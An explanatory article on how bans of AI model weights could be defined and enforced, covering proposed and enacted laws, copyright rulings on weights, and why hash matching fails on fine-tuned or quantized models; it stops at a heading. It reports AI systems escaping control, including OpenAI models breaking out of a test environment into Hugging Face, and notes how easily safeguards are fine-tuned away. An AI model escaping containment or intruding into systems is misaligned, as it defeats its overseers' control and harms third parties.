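# Scanning, hash matching and takedown of banned AI model weights

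## What would it mean to ban a set of AI model weights?

Scanning, hash matching and takedown are methods for finding illegal files and removing them from computers and websites. Online services use them against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and copyright owners use related methods against pirated films and music. They come up in debates about AI because a trained AI model is a file or a set of files. If a government outlawed a model, people could still store, alter, share and run copies of it, so enforcing the ban would require finding and deleting those copies.

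### What a model file is, and what people do to it

The files hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Running the model, called inference, means loading the weights into a computer's memory and using them to calculate an output, such as an answer to a typed question. Companies that sell closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

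Developers usually publish weights through a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. Hugging Face is the best known, and Civitai is a smaller one popular for image generators. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face. According to *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the legal technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it about three points behind the strongest closed model of the time on its index of AI capability. Anyone who owns or rents enough hardware can run K3 without contacting Moonshot.

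Downloaders often change what they download. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights. An adapter (often called a LoRA) is a small file of added weights that changes how a base model behaves without changing the base file. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and changes every stored value. For example, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, compared with 5.6 terabytes in a 16-bit format. Pruning removes some weights or whole layers to make the model smaller.

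Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning all produce a new file derived from the old one. The simplest kind of matching would miss the new file because it relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This copies no weights, but the new model can pick up much of the old one's ability. A law against one set of weights therefore might not apply to a second model that does much the same things, unless legislators wrote it to cover both. An industry letter that Willison (2026) quotes describes distillation as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling a model belonging to the American company Anthropic, and Moonshot denied it.

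### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model controls all access to it and can filter requests, cut off a customer or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that the developer then cannot revoke a download, limit how much somebody uses the model on their own hardware, or put safeguards back into a copy it does not control.

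People who download a model can quickly remove its safeguards. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can undo current methods for making a model resist tampering. In the institute's joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times better at resisting hostile fine-tuning, but a developer has to do that before release. The institute believes that nobody can reverse an open release, but that halting downloads can still slow the model's spread and a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

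A law that forbids developing a class of models stops future training runs but does not, by itself, affect copies already on people's disks. Officials would at least know whose data centre holds a closed model, but nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded an open-weight model and passed it on.

### Who proposes bans

The most far-reaching proposal before a legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors argued in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged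 that some of their AI systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers, and that the companies had not backed up earlier promises to halt development if it became unsafe.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary released with the announcement, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The clause about easy modification matters for open weights because a model that doesn't meet the definition at release could still come under the ban if a modest amount of fine-tuning would make it do so.

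The wording changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system meets the September bill's test if it outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

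Two provisions bear directly on existing files. The new department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison reflects how serious they consider the offence, but it fits model weights less well because, unlike a warhead, weights can be duplicated by copying a file.

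Sanders and Casar's summary mentions developing and deploying but not possession. A ban on only those two acts would have left a large gap, because it would not cover a person who merely keeps a copy of a forbidden model. The bill as introduced goes further, at least for one class of system. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and hacking into computers by circumventing restrictions. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

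Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already run, since the sponsors themselves say today's models can hack and automate research. On the same reading, if a model with openly published weights had one of the listed traits, everyone with a copy would possess a prohibited model, even if they never ran it again.

Support for a ban extends beyond Congress. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act before another warning incident. Miotti heads the campaign group ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that lawmakers in the United Kingdom want a ban there and that ControlAI is also working with legislators elsewhere. Britain already has a much narrower offence, aimed at image generators made to produce CSAM. Some American safety advocates are more cautious. The head of the Alliance for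 Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but said a more measured approach was needed.

### The case against broad restrictions

Another kind of ban, based on a model's country of origin, came up in the summer of 2026. After the release of Kimi K3, US officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and with the Entity List, a register of foreign firms subject to American export controls. Reports also spread that the administration might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that Beijing was considering export limits of its own. Sanctions would restrict dealings with a company, and an Entity List designation mainly restricts exports to it, but neither is a law against possessing the weights.

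The industry responded quickly. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter from 25 companies and organisations asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Within days it had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories argue that open weights let more firms take part in the AI economy, strengthen competition, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and give defenders the same class of tools that attackers have. They add that closed systems can also fail or be abused, in ways that outsiders cannot see. Where distillation breaks the law, they want targeted legal and commercial remedies. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that many signatories have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the hardware on which people run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral, which publish such models.

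An incident that same month lends some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it required submitting real attack code. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren cites the episode in arguing against an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models, but also expects such models to become capable of similar attacks before long and doubts that either government will tolerate frequent releases of models that capable.

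Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic asks instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Amodei also rejects the signatories' claim that wide access reliably favours defenders. In biology, he fears it favours attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to roll out.

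Testing before release is attractive because a model that fails has no copies in circulation yet. It cannot help with weights that are already public or with developers outside the scheme. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

### Can a ban on open weights be enforced?

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the letter's signatories that banning open models as a category is a terrible idea. But MacCarthy argues that safety reviews have no force unless dangerous models that fail them are banned, including models with public weights.

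MacCarthy quotes an opposing view from the AI reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." According to Peng, a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would simply download the files.

MacCarthy has two replies. First, people who want a dangerous model must get it and run it somewhere, which in practice means a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Second, laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material don't stop every offender, but MacCarthy thinks few people would repeal them for that reason. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would avoid it. MacCarthy sees foreign facilities and customers as the hard part, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow,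 technical risks. The United States could gain leverage for this by making safety compliance a condition of access to the American market.

The first of these replies is overstated. Someone who already has a copy doesn't need a hub, and an organisation with its own machines doesn't need a cloud provider, as Hugging Face itself showed with GLM 5.2. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the largest models. Few people own a machine that can hold 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory, so most users of a model like K3 would have to rent one. Mishcon de Reya also suggests in its commentary that hardware is easier to control than files, because chips are scarce and traceable while software is easily copied. In its view, restricting weights hinders low-level attackers but does little against anyone who can train or steal a model.

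Much of the disagreement depends on which harm the ban is meant to prevent. If the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with piracy, then driving away nine users in ten removes most of it, and MacCarthy's comparisons hold. But if one user with the right model could start a pandemic, any of the remaining tenth might do so, and Peng's objection applies. Even then, delay may be worth something because it gives defenders time to prepare.

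What a ban could achieve would depend on how well its enforcers carried out five tasks. They would have to define the prohibited model precisely enough for a court or a hub operator to say whether a given file falls under the law. They would have to recognise copies of it, including those changed by fine-tuning, quantization or pruning. They would have to find the copies, whether on a public hub, in cloud storage, on a private disk or running on somebody's chips. They would have to remove them, which takes legal power over whoever has the file and is therefore harder when the host is foreign. Since no search would find every copy, they would also have to deter people from keeping, sharing or running the rest, which is the purpose of a 20-year sentence.

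## Which models would the law count as prohibited?

Legislators could define a prohibited model by its intended purpose, what it can do in tests, the amount of computation used to train it, its name, or its lineage (the earlier models it derives from). The choice affects whether an altered copy is still illegal and whether someone holding a file can tell if it is illegal. The closest existing law, a British offence aimed at image generators, uses purpose.

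### Purpose: section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. A person would commit an offence by making or adapting a thing for use in creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The Act's term for such a thing is "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

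The wording of the offence never mentions AI, models or weights, so it has no technical definition that could go out of date. It applies to a "thing", which includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". That covers a full set of weights, the software around them, and a website that runs the model for paying customers without giving them the file. An adapter produces nothing without a base model, but it is also covered because the offence extends to things that facilitate the creation of images.

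The offence covers only models "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. Developers of ordinary image generators therefore fall outside it, even if somebody could use their models that way, although no clause exempts them by name. A ban on every model capable of producing abuse images might have outlawed many of these generators. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models. These offenders train an off-the-shelf model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered one anonymous page with links to models of 128 named victims.

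Section 46A does not require the forbidden use to be a model's only or main purpose. Courts may therefore have to decide hard cases, such as a model that someone fine-tuned for adult pornography while knowing that customers wanted it for sexual images of children.

Whether a model is prohibited depends on the purpose of whoever made or adapted it, not that of its current holder. Someone who keeps a generator that another person adapted to produce abuse images commits the offence even if they never run it. An ordinary, unaltered generator is not a CSA image-generator even if its holder plans to misuse it, though producing the images is already a crime under older law.

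A person charged with possession has a defence if they prove that the file arrived without any request and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possession or supply also has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the file was. Neither defence is open to someone who made or adapted the generator. Having to prove a defence could be hard on downloaders, because a file of weights is a long list of numbers and its purpose may not be apparent until somebody runs it.

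Section 46B adds defences for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world, and for the intelligence agencies and the online safety regulator Ofcom. A separate provision lets the Secretary of State authorise other organisations to hold such generators for testing. Enforcement depends on exceptions like these, because nobody can study a prohibited model or compute its hash without a copy. Hosts are also exempt if they store a generator unknowingly and promptly remove it once they learn what it is.

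Section 72 does not appear to be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State by default sets each starting date by regulation. In late August the Act's official text still marked section 72 as prospective, along with the matching sections for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The batch of offences that Powell reported in *MOJ circular* on 9 November did not include it. Until section 72 starts, it is legal to possess the fine-tuned models, although possessing the images is already an offence.

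A neighbouring offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is already in force and covers tools for making fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. It is an offence to make or supply such a tool, but not to possess one, and the maximum sentence is three years. A court decides a tool's purpose by asking what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances, so the prosecution need not prove what the maker privately intended. It is a defence to prove that all reasonable steps were taken to prevent use without the subject's consent. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and keep records of doing so, but a developer of open weights might find the defence harder to prove because downloaders can remove the safeguards. Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime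 with new duties*, 2026).

A law can define abuse-image generators by their purpose because these models are specialised and their makers often advertise what they are for. A definition based on purpose would miss most of the models that supporters of a ban on superintelligence worry about. A general model's ability to break into computers may come from the same training that makes it a good programmer, without anyone having built it for crime.

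### Tested capability

A ban based on tests would cover a dangerous model regardless of what its makers intended. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach by defining superintelligence in comparison with human performance. But test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries.

In a German copyright case, Munich Regional Court I considered whether the music generator Suno could reproduce six protected works (*Final Judgment of 31 July 2026*). GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, had its staff and lawyers enter identical prompts repeatedly, 4 times for one song and 176 times for another. It then picked the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court considered the possibility that only one prompt in 176 gives a close match.

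Suppose that one in 176 is the true rate and that each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing at least one match in n attempts is then 1 − (175/176)^n. Ten attempts would give a chance of about 5.5 per cent, and a tester would need about 526 to reach 95 per cent. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A statute would have to fix the number of attempts, the kinds of prompt, the tools available to the model and how much fine-tuning the tester may do first. The fine-tuning limit would be hard to set under the American bill's clause about easy modification, because "easily" has no agreed measure.

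A model's legal status can also change while the file stays the same. If someone finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to better software, a file that was legal to download in March could meet the definition by June.

Very few people could tell in advance whether a file is illegal under such a definition. Testing a model the size of Kimi K3 takes rented hardware, and testing whether it can help with biological weapons takes specialists. Testers would have to possess the model before they knew whether possession was a crime, so they would need an exemption like the British one. Everyone else would depend on published results and would risk breaking the law by possessing an untested model.

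### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. Developers can estimate it before they begin, which makes it the most convenient basis for controlling a model that does not exist yet. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or part of a word. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly below the 10^25 at which the Sanders and Casar bill would pause development. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would cross the line.

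The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, but with milder consequences. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to do extra testing and reporting.

The United States briefly applied a compute threshold to model weights. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for close allies. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The classification shows that a government can treat weights as a controlled item, but it is a weak precedent for a ban on open-weight models because it restricted exports rather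 than possession and left out weights that a developer had already published.

Training compute is a poor test of whether an existing model file is dangerous. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models over time. It would also catch large models that are harmless. A downloader can count the weights in a file but can't tell from it how many tokens the model was trained on, so anyone outside the company has to rely on its published figures or estimate the compute.

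### Names on a list

A public list of prohibited models would give people the most certainty, but section 46A does not provide one. If officials published each model's name and the cryptographic hashes of its files, a hub operator or downloader could check a file against the list without running it.

A list of prohibited models provides certainty because it covers very little. It omits every model that officials have not yet found and assessed, and the first copies of a new open-weight model would spread before anyone could add it to the list. Read literally, the list would also omit every altered copy of a listed model.

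The Suno judgment comes close to banning models by name. Munich Regional Court I forbade the company to store five songs and one refrain in the form of parameters, "as happened" in versions 3.5 and 4 of its generator. Suno could hardly escape the order by renaming version 4, because German courts read an injunction to cover later acts that share the same essential features. A judge applying that rule to a modified model would still have to decide which features are essential. The essential feature of a song is the music, but for a dangerous model it could be the weights, the ability they give, or how they were made.

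### Lineage, and when a modified model becomes a new one

A ban by lineage would extend each listing to models built from the listed one, including fine-tuned, quantized and pruned versions. It would work well alongside a list because each version would not need a new test.

It could also cover far too much. In a merger, somebody combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If A and B are two models with the same structure, a simple merger is

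W = αA + (1 − α)B

where α is the share taken from A. With α at 0.5, most people would call the result a descendant of A. With α at 0.01 it might behave almost exactly like B, but it still descends from A. A law would need some minimum share, or a test of what the merged model can do. A similar problem arises when a developer fine-tunes a prohibited model to remove its dangerous ability and succeeds. On lineage alone the repaired model is still illegal.

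The European Commission has already drawn a line of this kind. In guidelines published in July 2025, it explained when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with its own legal duties. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company modifying it would become a provider after using more than 10^25 operations.

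The kind of light fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. By the same 6ND estimate, training a model with 100 billion active weights on fifty examples of a thousand tokens each, run through once, takes about 3 × 10^16 operations, or three billionths of 10^25.

If a ban borrowed the one-third rule, a lightly fine-tuned copy would still count as the prohibited model, as an enforcer would want. But heavy further training would make it a new model in law, even if it kept every ability that led officials to ban the original. The Commission wrote the rule to divide responsibilities between businesses, and the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it is still dangerous.

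The person who made a derived model usually knows which model it was derived from. Others rely on its model hub page, which often names the base model. If the page doesn't name the base model, or names the wrong one, somebody has to prove the connection by comparing the weights.

### Are weights a copy of what went into them?

Courts have not had to decide whether one AI model counts as a copy of another under a ban. They have considered the related copyright question of whether a trained model is itself an illegal copy of its training material (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and two European courts have answered it differently.

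In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court of England and Wales found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its weights, as PPC Land reports. Getty, a picture agency, had argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which the developer had imported. The judge accepted that intangible things such as weights can be an "article" under British copyright law. But she held that a model that does not contain the pictures is not a copy of them, even though the developers had copied pictures during training.

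A week later, Munich Regional Court I reached the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. OpenAI argued that the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them, should cover copies inside a model. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court rejected this argument because authors would then bear the whole risk of memorisation and receive no payment. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal.

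The same court gave more detailed reasoning about weights in its Suno judgment of July 2026. Suno's training program cut recordings into pieces of about 10 to 50 milliseconds, turned each piece into numbers and deliberately discarded detail. It then adjusted initially random parameters over billions of calculations. The finished model contained no audio files. Suno argued that the weights held only learned patterns, and that GEMA had steered the generator towards the originals by typing in their lyrics.

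The court rejected both arguments. GEMA's prompts gave the lyrics, title and style but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the matches were too long and complex to be chance. Under the court's rule, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a work counts as reproduced if the parameters fix it in a form that technical means can make perceptible. The work doesn't need a file of its own. The court compared this with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail and hold the work as numbers. The copying took place in Germany because Suno's model sat on servers there. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says the model itself infringes.

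The Suno judgment is not final, and Morrison Foerster expects the prompts to be a focus of any appeal. The two German rulings come from the same chamber of one regional court, so they carry less weight than two independent decisions would. Each court made a finding of fact about a particular model, and the Munich judges wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data," so the German rulings conflict with *Getty* less than they appear to.

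For a ban on models, the rulings support treating a compressed or quantized version as the same object, since a loss of detail does not stop an MP3 from being a copy of a recording. They do not support banning a model merely because it was derived from a banned one. In both countries the judges looked for the protected work in the finished model, and the court in *Getty* rejected the idea that a model is a copy merely because copying went into making it. On that approach, a fine-tuned or pruned version of Suno's model would infringe only if the songs still came out of it.

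The comparison with songs is also limited, because an ability to write attack software has no original to check the output against. A judge can compare a melody with a model's output and hear whether they match, as the Munich court did without an outside expert. If legislators want a ban to cover derived models, they would be unwise to rely on courts to find that rule in copyright law.

### Four altered or rebuilt models

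The table applies the five definitions to four models that someone might hold after the original becomes illegal. The row for names is based on a literal list with no rule about derivatives.

| Basis of the ban | Lightly fine-tuned copy | Merged or pruned model | Model distilled from a banned one | Independent retraining with equal capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Usually; arguable if the new use is innocent | Depends on why its maker built it | Only if its maker had the forbidden purpose | Only if its maker had the forbidden purpose |
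| Tested capability | Yes, unless the tuning removed the ability | Only if the ability survived | Only if it learned the ability | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, if the original training counts | Pruned: yes, on the same condition. Merged: unclear how to add the totals | Only if its own training crossed the threshold | Only if its training crossed the threshold |
| Name on a list | No | No | No | No |
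| Lineage | Yes | Yes, though a merger needs a minimum share | Only if the law counts learning from outputs | No |

Distillation is the hardest case, because a lineage rule covers it only if the law counts learning from a model's outputs as descent. Proving descent would then require evidence of how the developer trained the model. For example, if the Anthropic model that Moonshot allegedly distilled were illegal, the status of every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would depend on a claim about training data that Moonshot denies and downloaders cannot check. The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of training on the banned model's outputs, because AI-written text is now common on the web and developers who train on web pages will pick some up by accident.

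Independent retraining is harder to ban. A team that never touched the prohibited model can build one that does the same things, and neither a list nor a lineage rule would apply to it. Only a capability test would reliably cover it, and somebody would have to run that test after each such training run.

A statute could combine the definitions. Officials would test models for dangerous capabilities and publish a list of those that failed. Descendants of a listed model would also be prohibited unless their makers used the same tests to show that the dangerous capability was gone. Ordinary users could check the list and the model's label, and a defence like the one in section 46A would protect those who had no reason to suspect that the label was false. Distilled and retrained models would need their own tests before release, because there would be no earlier file to match them against. For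 those models, the government would in practice be licensing developers, as the Sanders and Casar bill proposes.

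## Why does hash matching fail on altered weights?

Once officials publish a list of banned models, a hub operator needs a quick way to check files against it. Online services usually do this by comparing hashes. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash can match pictures that look alike even when their files differ, but it relies on facts about human vision that have no counterpart for weights.

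### Cryptographic hashes

SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It pads the file and splits it into blocks of 512 bits. It then starts with eight fixed numbers and mixes the first block into them through 64 rounds of additions, rotations and bit-by-bit logic. The result becomes the starting point for the next block, and the eight numbers left after the last block are the hash. A change anywhere in the file therefore disturbs every later step. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit as stored, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

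NIST, the US standards agency that publishes SHA-256, considers it computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. Accidental matches are also very unlikely. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counted 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face. In a collection of that size, the chance that any two different files share a hash is about 1 in 10^64. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical.

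A hash mismatch proves only that the files differ by at least one bit. The second file could be an unrelated model or the same model with one weight changed in its last digit, and the hashes would look equally unrelated in both cases.

### Perceptual hashes

PhotoDNA, which many online services use to find known abuse images, is designed to give similar codes for similar pictures. Microsoft has not published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It divides this into 36 overlapping squares and measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls across each one, horizontally and vertically. That gives four numbers per square, or 144 in all, each between 0 and 255. To compare two pictures, it calculates the distance between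 their lists of numbers, a and b:

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

If d is below a chosen threshold, the pictures count as a match. Steinebach knows of no official threshold.

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced a free alternative called PDQ. According to the documentation of imghash, a software library that includes PDQ, the algorithm shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 pixels, converts it to greyscale and blurs it. It then describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the 256 coarsest. Each pattern stronger than the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ between their hashes.

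Both methods tolerate JPEG recompression because it mainly removes fine detail, which the hashes don't use. When PhotoDNA shrinks a photograph 400 pixels wide, each new pixel stands for more than a hundred old ones, so small errors largely cancel out. Steinebach tested 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA matched 98.7 per cent of them after heavy JPEG compression, with no false matches. Cropping does more damage because it shifts the whole grid. After Steinebach cut nine rows and columns of pixels from the edges, only 16 per cent still matched.

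*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports much worse results on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At the same threshold, PhotoDNA missed 24.1 per cent of the pairs that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel judged to be the same picture, and made one false match. A looser threshold of 175 cut the misses to 17.8 per cent but produced 32 false matches. Their definition of the same picture allows for slight rotations and added logos, which may explain part of the gap with Steinebach's results. In both tests, a looser threshold catches more copies but produces more false matches.

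### Four weights, three files

A very small model shows why weights are harder to match. Suppose that it has four weights and decides whether an email is spam. It multiplies four measurements of the email by the weights, adds up the results, and answers "spam" if the total is above zero. For one email the measurements are 2, 1, 3 and 1. With weights of 0.62, −0.31, 0.18 and −0.87, the total is

(2 × 0.62) − 0.31 + (3 × 0.18) − 0.87 = 0.60

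Four bits can represent only 16 values. To quantize the model, its owner could store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and multiply it by 0.125 when running the model. The first weight, 0.62, becomes 5, which stands for 0.625. The others become −2, 1 and −7. Separately, somebody fine-tunes the original, which changes two of its weights by 0.01.

SHA-256 takes too many steps to compute by hand, so the table uses a toy hash. It starts with a total of zero. For each stored number, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number and keeps the last three digits. The original and fine-tuned weights are stored in hundredths.

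| Version | Stored numbers | Total for the email | Answer | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62, −31, 18, −87 | 0.60 | Spam | 722 |
| Quantized to four bits | 5, −2, 1, −7 | 0.50 | Spam | 057 |
| Fine-tuned | 63, −31, 18, −88 | 0.61 | Spam | 512 |

All three versions give the same answer, but their hashes are unrelated, as they would be with SHA-256. Nobody can recover the original hash by reversing the quantization, because a stored 5 could have come from any weight between about 0.56 and 0.69.

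Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned language models with their base models and found that most weights had changed very little or not at all. Most of the changed bits were among the least significant in each number, and weights almost never changed sign. But even one slightly altered weight changes the hash of the file that contains it.

### Why weights have no equivalent of PhotoDNA

An image hash can ignore fine detail because people hardly notice it. Nobody looks at weights, so there is no similar rule for deciding which differences matter. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's behavior. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards while barely changing its weights. Quantization alters every stored value but leaves the model's behavior much the same.

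An enforcer would need to check whether a model behaves like the banned one or descends from it, rather than whether it looks the same. These two tests can disagree. An independently retrained model can behave like the banned one without descending from it, and a descendant can behave differently if its owner has trained away a dangerous ability. Checking behaviour requires running the model, while checking descent requires a weight fingerprint, a statistic that stays recognisable after the weights are changed.

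Researchers have built something close to a perceptual hash for one family of models, the convolutional networks that recognise images. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, wanted to find copies quickly among thousands of shared models. According to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), their method selects the most important weights, measures how closely they follow a bell curve, and turns the results into a short code that should be similar for similar models.

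Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, found that this method failed on fine-tuned copies when the original weights did not follow a bell curve. Their replacement measures how lopsided and peaked the distribution of the largest weights is, and adds a description of the network's layers. They count two models as related if the distance between their hash codes is below 0.32. Fine-tuned copies stayed below that threshold, as did copies with fewer than 70 per cent of their weights pruned.

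This is weak evidence that the method could identify descendants of a banned model. Yang and Chen tested only eight small networks, and the closest unrelated pair was 0.35 apart, just above the cutoff. All eight had different designs, so the test does not show whether the method can distinguish two models that share a design but have no common ancestor. The code also matched distilled models, which had the same design as the originals but had learned from their outputs. The matches may therefore reflect the design and style of training more than copied weights.

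In *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results with a neural network trained to produce the codes. At their strictest threshold, the network recognised every fine-tuned and pruned copy and wrongly flagged 2.69 per cent of unrelated models. Hugging Face had about 2.75 million model repositories in March 2026. If the same error rate held, checking them all against a single banned model would produce about 74,000 false alarms. Liu and colleagues also worked with image networks, which are far smaller than the language models that a ban on dangerous capabilities would cover.

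### Hashing parts of a model

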